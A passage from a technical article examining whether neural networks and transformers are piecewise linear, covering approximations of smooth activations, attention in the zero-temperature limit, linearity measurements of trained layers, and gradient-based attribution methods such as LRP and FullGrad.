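They chose the coefficients to minimise the total squared error over the whole line. The largest error, at zero, is still 0.156, hardly better than ReLU's 0.170. The slope at zero is off by 0.55, slightly worse than ReLU's 0.5.

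Their method, ReGELU2, computes outputs with the exact GELU and uses the three-ReLU function only for the derivative during training. This saves memory because each unit then has to store only which of four slopes applies. Under full fine-tuning, a vision transformer reached 89.31% with ReGELU2 and 89.23% with the true derivative. The SiLU version, ReSiLU2, lowered the language model LLaMA-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 40.75% to 39.86%. Training evidently tolerates large errors in the slopes of individual units, but these experiments do not measure the accuracy of a network that runs on three-ReLU units.

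Later designs vary in where they put their segments. *eMamba* (2025) uses 17 segments for SiLU between -7 and 7, with an error of at most 3% in each, and reports that training with ReLU instead of SiLU significantly reduces accuracy. *DAPA* (2026) weights the error by how often each input value occurs, so the fit is closest for the most common values. This is a sensible criterion for explanation too, although rare inputs are sometimes the ones that need explaining. Some designs, such as *Uni-SFU* (2026), mix pieces of different polynomial degrees, so a network built from them is no longer piecewise linear.

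### How errors grow through the layers

An error in one layer changes the input to the next. The next layer can multiply that error by at most its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, because it never moves two numbers further apart.

Consider a chain of layers with one unit each, where every layer doubles its input, subtracts 1 and applies the activation. Suppose the outputs of the SiLU and ReLU versions differ by at most e after some layer. The next layer doubles this difference to at most 2e, and applying ReLU to both values would not increase it. Using SiLU instead of ReLU on the same value adds at most 0.278, so the new bound is 2e + 0.278. If both versions start with the same input, the bound after L layers is 0.278·(2^L - 1). Zhang and colleagues split the error in the same way when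 they compose a network with itself many times.

| Layers | Worst-case limit | Actual gap, input 1 | Actual gap, input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.17 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 4.18 | 1.28 | 0.27 |

With input 3, the ReLU chain reaches 33 after four layers and the SiLU chain reaches 32.73, which is under 1% lower. With input 1, the ReLU chain stays at 1 while the SiLU chain falls to about -0.27, so replacing SiLU with ReLU completely changes the result. The upper limit on the gap between the chains is nevertheless the same for both inputs. After 20 layers that limit is about 292,000, although the actual gap for input 1 never exceeds 1.3.

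The limit is loose because it uses the worst case everywhere at once. A unit is off by the full 0.278 only when its sum is close to 1.278 or -1.278. A unit whose sum is well below zero passes on almost none of the error it receives, which is why the gap stops growing for input 1. In a wide layer, the weight matrix also stretches some directions much more than others, and the limit is calculated as if the error always pointed in the most stretched direction. Errors from different units also partly cancel when the next layer gives them weights of opposite sign.

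Guaranteeing a limit on the error may therefore require far more segments than the network needs in practice. In the chain, each additional layer doubles the limit. The error of a fit with k segments falls as 1/k², so keeping the limit unchanged takes about 1.4 times as many segments per unit for each added layer. More segments also allow more activation patterns. A layer of m units has at most 2^m patterns with ReLU and at most 7^m with seven segments per unit. Many of these patterns never occur, but a more faithful piecewise linear copy will generally take longer to describe.

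### Values can agree while slopes do not

The rescaled activation SiLU(Kx)/K approaches ReLU as K grows, but its slope at zero is 1/2 for every K. ReLU's slope is 0 just left of zero and 1 just right of it, so the slopes of the two functions still differ by about 1/2 just either side of zero, however close their values become.

The two-unit network from the first section shows what this can do to an explanation. Its output is 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5, where h1 and h2 apply ReLU to x1 + x2 - 1 and x1 - x2. At the input (0.5, 0.6) these sums are 0.1 and -0.1, so only h1 is on. Replacing ReLU with SiLU has the following effect:

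| | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Slope in x1 | 2 | -0.25 |
| Slope in x2 | 2 | 2.45 |
| Gradient times input for x1 | 1 | -0.13 |

The outputs are close, but the slope in x1 has changed sign. Gradient times input, which multiplies each input by the output's slope with respect to it, therefore gives x1 a positive score in one network and a negative score in the other. If we use SiLU(100x)/100 instead and move the input to (0.5, 0.501), the slopes in the SiLU column stay the same and the two networks' outputs differ by less than 0.0005. Each gradient is correct for its own network, but it would be a mistake to present the gradient of the piecewise linear copy as an explanation of the smooth original.

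This kind of disagreement occurs only for inputs near a boundary. The slopes of SiLU and ReLU differ by more than 0.1 only when the unit's sum lies between about -0.9 and 0.9. Whether gradients from a ReLU copy are usable therefore depends on how many of the network's sums fall in that range, which can be measured for a given network and set of inputs.

A theorem by Yang and colleagues bounds the error in the training gradient using only the errors in the layers' values, but it assumes that both networks have bounded second derivatives. Under that assumption, close values do guarantee close slopes. If two functions on the whole real line differ by at most ε and their second derivatives differ by at most C, their slopes differ by at most √(2Cε). A piecewise linear network breaks the assumption at its kinks, where the slope jumps. Yang and colleagues argue that kinks occupy a vanishingly small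 set of inputs and can be thought of as rounded off. But tighter rounding makes C larger, so the theorem gives little assurance about the gradient at an input near a kink.

One approximation can also match a function's slope better than another but its value worse. *SpikySpace* (2026) replaces SiLU with a curve built from powers of two, which differs from SiLU by up to 0.316 in value and 0.263 in slope. ReLU is closer in value, differing by at most 0.278, but its slope differs by up to 0.5, about twice as much as the curve's. Someone studying gradients therefore has reason to prefer the curve, even though it is not piecewise linear.

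### Gated layers become piecewise quadratic

Replacing SiLU with ReLU makes a SwiGLU layer piecewise quadratic rather than piecewise linear. A unit with gate sum g and second sum v then outputs zero when g is negative and the product g·v, which is quadratic in the layer's input, when g is positive.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU in SwiGLU can cause an error of up to 0.278·|v|, where v is the factor that multiplies SiLU's output. The error has no fixed limit because v can be arbitrarily large. Liu and colleagues exclude SwiGLU from their main theorems because it grows quadratically for large inputs, but they expect their analysis to extend to it with minor changes.

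Making the layer piecewise linear would require a further approximation, this time of the product. Since

g·v = ((g + v)² - (g - v)²)/4

it is enough to approximate squares. A segment of width h that joins two points on the graph of x² is off by h²/4 in the middle. Covering the range from 0 to 10 with an error of at most 0.01 takes 50 equal segments, and covering 0 to 100 takes 500. GELU and SiLU are easier because they straighten out on both sides, so a fixed number of segments is enough for the whole line. A square never straightens out, and the cost rises with the range of inputs. Piecewise linear language therefore suits a gated layer much less well than a plain GELU layer, unless one holds the gate at the value it took on a particular input, which makes the layer affine in everything else.

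### Soft regions

Instead of fitting straight segments to a smooth unit, we can keep the unit as it is and soften the idea of a region. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, start from their description of a ReLU unit as a choice between two affine maps, the sum z and the constant zero, where the unit outputs whichever is larger. A soft unit takes a weighted average of the two. The weights come from a softmax over the two values, so the weight on z is

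e^z/(e^z + e^0) = σ(z)

and the output is σ(z)·z + (1 - σ(z))·0, which is exactly SiLU(z). The same step turns max pooling into a softmax-weighted average. GELU also fits this description if the weight on z is Φ(z).

Balestriero and Baraniuk interpret the weight as the probability that the input belongs to each region, assuming that a layer's inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian clusters. Even when real inputs don't fit this assumption, the soft weights are useful because they indicate how close an input is to a boundary, which a hard activation pattern does not. A weight near 0 or 1 means that the unit's sum is far from its switching point, and a weight near 1/2 means that it is close.

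A parameter β between 0 and 1 controls how sharply the unit chooses between 0 and z. The unit multiplies both values by K = β/(1 - β) before the softmax, so its output is z·σ(Kz), which equals SiLU(Kz)/K. At β = 0.5 this is SiLU. As β approaches 1 it becomes ReLU, and as β approaches 0 both softmax weights tend to 1/2 and it becomes the linear function z/2. At β = 0.75, K is 3 and the largest gap from ReLU is 0.093.

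In the two-unit network with SiLU, the output is a weighted average of the four regional formulas, with one weight for each activation pattern. At (0.5, 0.6) the weight on z is 0.525 for the first unit and 0.475 for the second. Multiplying these gives the pattern weights:

| Units on | Weight | Value of the regional formula |
|---|---|---|
| h1 and h2 | 0.249 | 1.0 |
| h1 only | 0.276 | 0.7 |
| h2 only | 0.226 | 0.8 |
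| neither | 0.249 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.75, which is also the SiLU network's output. No formula dominates, because the input is close to the corner where all four regions meet. At (20, 10), the pattern with both units on has a weight above 0.9999, so the network behaves almost exactly like its ReLU counterpart.

The average of the four local matrices at (0.5, 0.6) is (-0.38, 2.48), whereas the gradient is (-0.25, 2.45). They differ because the gradient also includes the effect of the averaging weights changing with the input. The averaged matrix and averaged offset together reproduce the output exactly, while the gradient describes how the output responds to a small change in the input. In a ReLU network, the same matrix serves both purposes because the weights are fixed at 0 or 1 throughout a region.

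## Are transformers piecewise linear, or close to it?

Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, are not piecewise linear even with ReLU activations, because attention and normalisation curve the function. Three weaker claims are easy to confuse: that transformers can approximate any piecewise linear function with weights chosen for that purpose, that a limiting version of the transformer is piecewise linear, and that trained transformers behave almost linearly on real text. Theorems support the first two under important conditions, and experiments on the third have had mixed results so far.

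### Where attention and normalisation depart from piecewise linearity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each one. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer, which combines information from different tokens, and a feedforward layer, which processes each token's vector separately. Both layers have residual connections.

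Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, write out the whole architecture as explicit functions. Attention computes its output for token i from the token vectors x_1, ..., x_N in four steps:

| Step | Formula | Effect on piecewise linearity |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q, and likewise k_j and v_j | None, since these maps are affine |
| Scores | s_ij = q_i · k_j | Multiplies two functions of the input, so scores are quadratic |
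| Weights (softmax) | w_ij = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i1) + ... + e^(s_iN)) | Exponentiates and divides |
| Output | w_i1 v_1 + ... + w_iN v_N | Multiplies weights by values, which both depend on the input |

A layer usually runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. In models that generate text, a mask removes the scores of later tokens, so each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it.

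Normalisation is also not piecewise linear. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. Apart from learned scaling factors and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this puts all results on a sphere. A piecewise linear map can only produce finitely many flat patches, and a sphere contains no flat patch larger than a single point. Layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean, is not piecewise linear for the same reason.

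Fixing the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input removes all of these departures from piecewise linearity. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this to write a model's computation on that input as a linear map, but still describes transformers as globally nonlinear.

### Two tokens at several temperatures

Suppose that there are two tokens with one number each, a and b, and that each token's query, key and value all equal its number. For the first token, the scores are a² and ab. We can control how concentrated the weights are by dividing the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax. The weight on the first token is then σ(a(a - b)/τ), where σ is the sigmoid function, and the output is

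b + (a - b)·σ(a(a - b)/τ)

The table gives the result at two inputs (a, b). The last row is the limit as τ approaches zero, which is hard attention, where all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token.

| τ | Weight on first token at (2, 1) | Output at (2, 1) | Slope in a at (2, 1) | Slope in b at (2, 1) | Output at (0.1, -1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.62 | 1.62 | 0.80 | 0.26 | -0.44 |
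| 1 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.20 | -0.09 | -0.42 |
| 0.25 | 0.9997 | 1.9997 | 1.004 | -0.002 | -0.33 |
| limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

At (2, 1) the scores are 4 and 2, and at τ = 0.25 both the output and the slopes are close to their limits. At (0.1, -1) the scores are 0.01 and -0.1, which are so close together that the output is still far from its limit at τ = 0.25 and only gets close at about τ = 0.01.

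The slope in b at τ = 1 is negative, even though the second token has a positive weight of 0.12. Raising b increases the number that this weight multiplies, but it also raises the score ab, which moves weight from the larger number to the smaller one. The second effect is stronger here. This shift in weight cannot happen inside a linear region, where the coefficients stay fixed.

### ReLU in place of softmax

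Some researchers have replaced the softmax with ReLU, which removes the exponential and the division. In the two-token example, the output becomes a³ + ab² when a and b have the same sign, and a³ otherwise, so the function is piecewise cubic. Lai and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The scores are quadratic in the input, ReLU either keeps each score or sets it to zero, and multiplying by the values raises the degree to three.

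ReLU feedforward layers leave the degree unchanged, while each further attention layer can triple it, so an encoder or decoder with t layers is a piecewise polynomial of degree at most 3^t. The smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has twelve layers, so the limit would be 531,441. Residual connections do not affect the result, but Lai and colleagues leave out layer normalisation because it doesn't fit their framework. They also warn that softmax is not a natural smooth replacement for ReLU, so the theorem about cubic pieces does not mean a softmax transformer is close to cubic.

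### Hard attention

Hard attention lowers the degree to one because, where one token has the highest score, the output is that token's value, which is an affine function of its vector. In the example, hard attention returns the larger of a and b when a is positive and the smaller when a is negative.

The output is continuous across the boundary between pieces at a = b, where the two tokens have equal scores and equal values. It jumps by |b| across the boundary at a = 0, where both scores are zero but the values differ. Hard attention produces such a jump wherever two tokens tie for the highest score and their values differ. Softmax smooths out these jumps at any positive temperature.

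Boundaries can also be curved. Suppose the key encodes a token's position in a way that adds 1 to the second token's score. The scores are then a² and ab + 1, and the highest-scoring token changes on the hyperbola a(a - b) = 1. The output jumps by 1/|a| when the input crosses this curve. In general, two tokens tie where a quadratic equation in the input holds, because both the query and the keys depend on the input.

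A transformer with hard attention, ReLU feedforward layers and no normalisation is affine on each of finitely many pieces at any depth. On any piece, the vectors entering the next layer are affine functions of the original input, so that layer's attention scores are again quadratic and its outputs again affine. However, the pieces need not be polytopes and the function usually has jumps, so much of the earlier analysis of ReLU networks, such as convex pieces and matching values at the boundaries, does not carry over.

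### Transformers can approximate piecewise linear functions

Hard attention's jumps disappear if tokens that tie for the highest score always have the same value. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* (Gu, Yang and Zhou, 2026) uses this to build transformers that imitate maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several affine functions. If the same numbers serve as both scores and values, hard attention returns exactly their maximum.

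Softmax attention returns a weighted average that lies slightly below the maximum. When the scores are multiplied by λ, the shortfall for two numbers that differ by d is d/(1 + e^(λd)). This equals the gap between ReLU and a rescaled SiLU from the previous section, and it is never more than 0.278/λ. Gu, Yang and Zhou prove that the error of their whole construction also falls in proportion to 1/λ.

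The network first has to compute the p affine functions, each of which may depend on every token. A feedforward layer applies the same function to all tokens, so the construction adds a different constant vector to each position, which moves the tokens into separate parts of the space. The feedforward layer can then use a single piecewise linear function to apply a different linear map at each position. One attention layer adds up the results, and a later one takes the maxima. Three blocks are enough for one maxout layer, provided that p is no larger than the number of tokens.

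Maxout networks can compute every continuous piecewise linear function, so transformers can approximate them all on any bounded set. The transformer size given by the theorems depends heavily on what we know about the function. For example, the first section described a network with two hidden units and four linear regions. If we treat its two inputs as tokens with one number each, the theorem for ReLU networks gives a transformer with four blocks, each with six attention heads and 60 feedforward units. The theorem for arbitrary piecewise linear functions uses only the number of regions, and it gives 3,069 blocks for the same function.

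Gu and colleagues also show that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth. They state that transformers are not piecewise linear, so they define an architecture as having at least as many regions as any piecewise linear function it can approximate to any accuracy. With four tokens of one number each, their formula implies that every three additional blocks multiply the guaranteed number of regions by at least 49.

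These theorems show what transformers can compute with suitable weights. A trained attention head might compute a maximum, but the theorems give no evidence that it does. Like the corresponding theorem for ReLU networks, they rule out very little about what a given model computes.

### Regions in the zero-temperature limit

Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, study the zero-temperature limit. They begin with a single head whose keys stay fixed while the query varies. The queries for which token j scores highest form a polytope, because they are the solutions of the linear inequalities q·k_j ≥ q·k_l. Together these polytopes form a power diagram, which assigns each point q to the site k_j with the smallest squared distance minus a weight, |q - k_j|² - w_j. If w_j = |k_j|², this expression equals |q|² - 2q·k_j, which is smallest for the token with the highest score.

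A key with a large norm gets a large weight, and some keys get no region. For example, if the query is a single number and the keys are -1, 0 and 1, the token with key 0 never scores higher than both of the others. If all keys have the same norm, the rule reduces to choosing the key nearest the query.

With fixed values, the head returns the same value vector for every query in a region, so its output can change only when the query crosses a boundary. Su and Liu also define an auxiliary version of attention that is continuous and tropical rational (a difference of two maxima of affine functions). This version requires an output on a logarithmic scale and values that grow exponentially as the temperature falls, and they describe it as a formal device, not as a standard transformer.

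This analysis covers only changes in the query. Su and Liu note that in full self-attention the keys also vary, which makes the boundaries quadratic in the input. Still, varying the query alone approximates what happens when the last token changes in a model that generates text. The mask prevents information from flowing backwards, so the keys and values of all earlier tokens stay the same in every layer, and only the last token's own key and value change with its query.

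For a stack of blocks, Su and Liu count the regions in the space of one token's vector, with the context's keys held fixed. The largest number of regions that any choice of weights can produce grows as

Θ(N^(min(H, d-1)·L))

where N is the number of tokens, H is the number of heads in each block, d is the dimension of the token vectors and L is the number of blocks. The symbol Θ means that the maximum stays between two constant multiples of this expression as N grows, while H, d, L and the width of the feedforward layers stay fixed.

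The exponent grows with the number of heads because each head selects one of N tokens, which allows at most N^H combinations in a block with H heads. If there are many heads and few dimensions, most combinations never occur. In this count, the scores are linear functions of the token's vector with no constant term, so the selection depends only on the vector's direction. Directions in d dimensions form a space of dimension d - 1, so the exponent stops growing once H reaches d - 1. Each further block can divide every existing region again, so L blocks multiply the exponent by L.

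Su and Liu show that the bound is attainable by choosing weights that map many separate boxes onto one common box, which the next block then divides again. The upper bound assumes that no boundary condition vanishes across an entire region.

For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 heads, 12 blocks, 768 dimensions and a context of 1,024 tokens, the expression comes to about 10^433. Because the expression is a growth rate, this figure indicates only the order of complexity it allows. More importantly, the bound applies to what Su and Liu call a skeleton, which has attention at zero temperature, ReLU feedforward layers, residual connections and no normalisation. It does not apply to a trained softmax transformer, which has no linear regions to count.

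### How close softmax comes to the limit

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the highest-scoring token is the same at every temperature. We can therefore divide the queries of an ordinary softmax head into the same regions, according to which token receives the most weight. This division is more informative the more weight that token receives. If 1,000 tokens have nearly equal scores, the top token gets about 0.1% of the weight, and its value would be a poor approximation of the weighted average.

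Su and Liu quantify this with the margin δ by which the highest score exceeds all others. Every other token then has a weight of at most e^(-δ/τ), so the output differs from the winning token's value by at most

D·(N - 1)·e^(-δ/τ)

where D is the largest distance between that value and any other. In the two-token example at (2, 1) and τ = 1, δ is 2 and D is 1, so the limit is 0.135, and the actual gap is 0.119. A similar bound applies to the output's derivative with respect to the query, which also shrinks exponentially as δ grows. As with SiLU and ReLU, the slopes therefore agree closely away from the boundaries but not necessarily near them.

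Standard models use a temperature of 1 after the usual scaling of the scores. With 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees an error below 1% of D only if the top score leads by about 11.5. The top token then has e^11.5, or roughly 100,000, times the weight of any other. The theorem applies to one head with fixed keys and values. It does not cover how errors accumulate over many layers, where an early error can change which token scores highest later.

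### Is attention concentrated in trained models?

Researchers usually measure concentration by the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero if one token has all the weight and grows as the weight spreads out. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots the entropy of individual heads for successive queries. In some heads, it always stays below a value such as 0.00001, so one token receives more than 99.9999% of the weight and the head is hard attention in practice. In other heads, the entropy varies from query to query.

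Averages for Meta's LLaMA models in *Contribution Weights* (2026) suggest that much of the concentration involves the first token of the text, which receives a disproportionate share of the weight. The average entropy across layers and heads is 2.61 without that token and substantially lower with it. An entropy of 2.61 is equivalent to an even spread over about 14 tokens if calculated with natural logarithms, or about six if calculated with base 2.

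A head can therefore have low entropy while adding little information about the text. In a text-generating model, the first token's vector cannot depend on anything that follows. If the text always starts with the same marker, a head that puts nearly all its weight on that marker adds almost the same vector every time. Hard attention describes such a head well, but it captures little of how the model uses context. The weight that varies with the text is spread over several tokens on average, so approximating it with a single token is least accurate.

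### Are trained layers nearly linear?

Several studies test whether one linear map can replace a layer or block on ordinary text. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) compared token vectors before and after each layer in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models and found a nearly perfect linear relationship, with a similarity score of 0.99 out of 1.

Much of this score comes from the residual connection. If a layer adds a vector one tenth as long as its input, a linear map that just copies the input misses only about 1% of the squared length, no matter how nonlinearly the layer computes that vector. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that the linearity falls when they subtract the residual part, and they attribute this to the small size of the layers' own outputs.

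*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoids the problem by fitting only what the feedforward layer adds. Whipp recorded the inputs and outputs of all twelve feedforward layers in three small language models on Wikipedia text, fitted an affine map to each layer by least squares, and measured the share of variance the map explains on held-out tokens (R²). In GPT-2, this share ranges from 0.996 in the third layer to 0.22 in the ninth.

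GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and GELU activation, but their layers differ considerably in how linear they are. In the second layer, the affine map explains 95% of the variance in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia. Replacing the layer with the map raises perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 1.1 in GPT-2 and by 63 in Pythia. Whipp concludes that linearity depends on what a particular layer has learned, not on the architecture. Results from one model therefore may not hold for another, even if the two have the same architecture.

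He also tested whether the remainder is a simple product of input features, by adding a small layer that multiplies pairs of them. The median gain in R² across all 36 layers was below 0.01. The extra products usually explained little even in the third model, llama-160m, whose gated layers multiply by design.

R² is an imperfect measure of how much a layer's approximation error affects the model's predictions. A few coordinates of the token vectors vary far more than the rest, in one case about 100 times as much as the median, so they dominate the variance that R² measures. Replacing layers with similar R² can also affect predictions by different amounts. The second layer of llama-160m has an R² of 0.47, close to the 0.45 of Pythia's layer, but replacing it raises perplexity by 19, compared with 63 for Pythia's.

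Balogh (2026), in *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, measured the effect on predictions in six GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. He replaced one feedforward layer at a time and found the following range for each model:

| Model | Smallest rise in perplexity | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.38% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
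| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

He tested all layers of GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B, all but the first of GPT-2 Medium, and five or six layers of each of the other models. Most middle layers can be replaced with little harm to performance, but in several models one or two layers are indispensable.

Balogh then looked for the tokens on which the nonlinearity matters. A list of such tokens from one set of Wikipedia articles was useless on another set, with a correlation of 0.041 between tokens' scores on the two sets. The nonlinear computation matters for the same word in some contexts and not in others, which makes it hard to mark off a fixed part of the vocabulary as linear.

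Replacing several layers with linear maps may fail even when replacing any one of them works. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fits linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B. R² rises from 0.168 in the first block to 0.930 in the last. Replacing only the last block raises perplexity by 1.71. Replacing five blocks in sequence raises it by 151, and R² falls from 0.94 to 0.60, because each replacement changes the inputs that later blocks receive. A linear map that approximates a block well on its usual inputs may therefore fail on other inputs.

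These fits measure how well a single affine map approximates a layer, not whether the layer is piecewise linear. A layer with a low R² can still have a simple piecewise linear description. For example, |x| has just two linear pieces, but if x and −x are equally common, the best affine map explains none of its variance. A high R² shows that one affine map is nearly enough for typical inputs, which is a stronger property than piecewise linearity, though it holds only up to the remaining error.

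Comparing a layer's derivatives at different inputs is a more direct way to compare its local linear maps. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed 50 Jacobians for each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, each at the last token of a different prompt. They scored pairs of Jacobians from 0 to 1 by the similarity of the directions they stretch most. The scores reach about 0.8 in early and late layers but are lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 even for prompts about the same concept.

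A ReLU network has the same Jacobian throughout each linear region, but its Jacobians in different regions may be completely different. Skifstad and colleagues find that Jacobians at unrelated prompts resemble each other. This supports their use of one precomputed set of Jacobians to steer a model's outputs, but it does not give an exact formula around any one input. The Jacobians agree least in the middle layers, which is also where Whipp measured GPT-2's feedforward layers to be least linear.

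### Most of the embedding space is never visited

A language model's input is a sequence of tokens from a fixed dictionary. The embedding step turns each token into a vector, so only a finite set of vectors can occur as input. GPT-2's dictionary has 50,257 tokens, so if we fix the context and vary one token, the model can receive at most 50,257 different inputs. The formula for the zero-temperature skeleton allows something like 10^433 regions for that token's vector, and almost all of them would contain no token.

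The number of regions in embedding space is therefore a poor measure of how many different things a language model does with text. Derivatives have a related weakness, because they describe the effect of moving a token's vector slightly, and no edit to the text makes such a small change. Replacing one word with another moves the vector a long way, possibly across many region boundaries. Later layers receive more varied vectors, but these too come from a finite number of possible prompts. The rest of the space matters when someone feeds in vectors directly or alters them inside the network, as in steering.

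Having finitely many inputs also makes one version of the claim trivially true, because for any finite set of points, some continuous piecewise linear function matches the model exactly on all of them. Calling a language model piecewise linear on the text it can receive is informative only if there are far fewer pieces than texts. The linear fits to trained layers suggest that whether this is true varies between models and between layers.

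## Does the linear map at an input explain the network's output there?

In a piecewise linear network, the local map turns the output into an exact sum. Around an input x the output is Ax + c, so multiplying each input coordinate by its slope gives one share per coordinate, and these shares plus the offset add up to the output. This is gradient times input, the simplest attribution that yields exact sums. (An attribution divides an output into shares and assigns them to inputs or internal parts.)

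The two-unit network from the first section computes y = 2·h1 - 3·h2 + 0.5, where h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1) and h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2). Its shares at two neighbouring inputs are:

| | At (1.5, 1.4) | At (1.4, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Units on | h1 and h2 | h1 only |
| Slopes | -1 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| Share of x1 | -1.5 | 2.8 |
| Share of x2 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Offset | -1.5 | -1.5 |
| Output | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The inputs differ by 0.1 in each coordinate and the outputs by 0.3, but the share of x1 changes from negative to positive. The arithmetic in both columns is correct, but it is much less clear what it explains about the network.

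Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate two such questions with a linear example. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and the capital in ten years will be 1.05 times the first amount plus 10 times the second. The slopes, 1.05 and 10, show where the next dollar should go. Multiplying each slope by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which shows how the total of $115,000 comes about. The slopes and the products rank the investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are right. In this example only the products depend on the amounts invested. In a piecewise linear network the slopes also depend on the input, because they change from region to region.

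### Relevance propagation gives the same shares

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) looks like a different method. It starts with the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the things that entered its sum. If unit j has relevance R_j and its sum is z_j, then an incoming unit i with value a_i and weight w_ij receives

(a_i·w_ij / z_j)·R_j

and the bias receives (b_j / z_j)·R_j.

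At (1.5, 1.4) the hidden units have the values 1.9 and 0.1. The output of 4.0 is 3.8 - 0.3 + 0.5, so h1 receives 3.8, h2 receives -0.3 and the output bias receives 0.5. The next step divides up the two hidden units:

| Relevance passed on by | To x1 | To x2 | To its bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 (3.8) | 3.0 | 2.8 | -2.0 |
| h2 (-0.3) | -4.5 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Total | -1.5 | 7.0 | -2.0 |

The inputs get the same shares as before, and the biases together receive 0.5 - 2.0 = -1.5, which is the offset. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) shows why. Going from output k through hidden unit j to input i takes two steps. The first multiplies by a_j, and the second divides by z_j. When the ReLU is on, a_j equals z_j, so the two cancel. This leaves the input's value times the weights along the path, and adding up all paths through active units gives gradient times input.

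The equivalence holds only if the relevance starts from the class score, before any softmax or sigmoid, and the denominators include the biases. Without the biases in the denominators, the inputs in the example would also receive the biases' share of the relevance, giving them -2.90 and 6.90. LRP implementations also add a small constant to the denominators to avoid dividing by numbers near zero, and the match is exact only as that constant goes to zero. The equivalence does not apply to LRP's other rules for dividing relevance.

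The last condition concerns the activation function. Ancona and colleagues prove that for any activation f, this form of LRP is gradient times input with each unit's slope f'(z) replaced by the ratio f(z)/z. For ReLU the two are equal, so this form of LRP equals gradient times input. Shrikumar and colleagues state this result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A unit that clips its sum to between -1 and 1 is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 and its ratio is 1/2. Armenta shows that, for continuous activations, the ratio is constant on each side of zero only if the graph consists of two half-lines that meet at the origin, as with ReLU, leaky ReLU and the absolute value. With a sigmoid, f(0) is 1/2, so the ratio grows without limit near z = 0. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated the relevance on a few inputs and gave no meaningful result.

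The table also shows why the share of x1 changes sign. The unit h2 contributes only -0.3 to the output, but this is the sum of two much larger amounts, -4.5 from x1 and 4.2 from x2. At the boundary x1 = x2, these amounts cancel exactly, so both can disappear when the unit turns off without changing the output. Armenta proves that at every boundary where a single unit switches, the shares and the offset may jump, but their jumps add up to zero. Continuity of the output therefore doesn't limit how far each share can jump.

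### What to do with the biases

The offset is part of the output, but it belongs to no input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, divide it among the individual units. They treat each bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so doubling all its inputs doubles its output, and for such a network gradient times input alone adds up to the output. Separating the real inputs from the extra ones gives

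output = sum of (input × slope in that input) + sum of (bias × slope in that bias)

In the worked network at (1.5, 1.4), the biases of h1, h2 and the output are -1, 0 and 0.5, and the output's slopes with respect to them are 2, -3 and 1. Multiplying each bias by its slope gives contributions of -2, 0 and 0.5 to the output. Batch normalisation adds further constants to the sum of these contributions because it subtracts a stored mean. Srinivas and Fleuret report that these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

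Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, tested how much biases matter by setting them to zero in more than 20 image classifiers. All the networks with batch normalisation were sensitive to this, and most became useless, but most of the networks without it hardly changed. An explanation that ignores the offset therefore omits little of the computation in some networks but an essential part of it in others.

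Including the bias doesn't necessarily make an explanation more informative. Srinivas and Fleuret discuss the function 1 - ReLU(1 - x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the explanation attributes none of the output to x and all of it to a bias. This correctly describes the local map, but the output would have been 0 at x = 0, so someone asking what made the output high would expect x to be part of the answer.

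In a convolutional network, each unit has a position in the image, so the bias shares can also be drawn as a picture. The method FullGrad takes the absolute values of the shares, rescales each unit map to the range from 0 to 1, enlarges the maps to the size of the image and adds them. In a test on the classifier VGG-16, Srinivas and Fleuret blackened the pixels that each method ranked lowest, and the output changed least with FullGrad's ranking. In a second test, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from all images and retrained a classifier, and its accuracy fell most with FullGrad's ranking.

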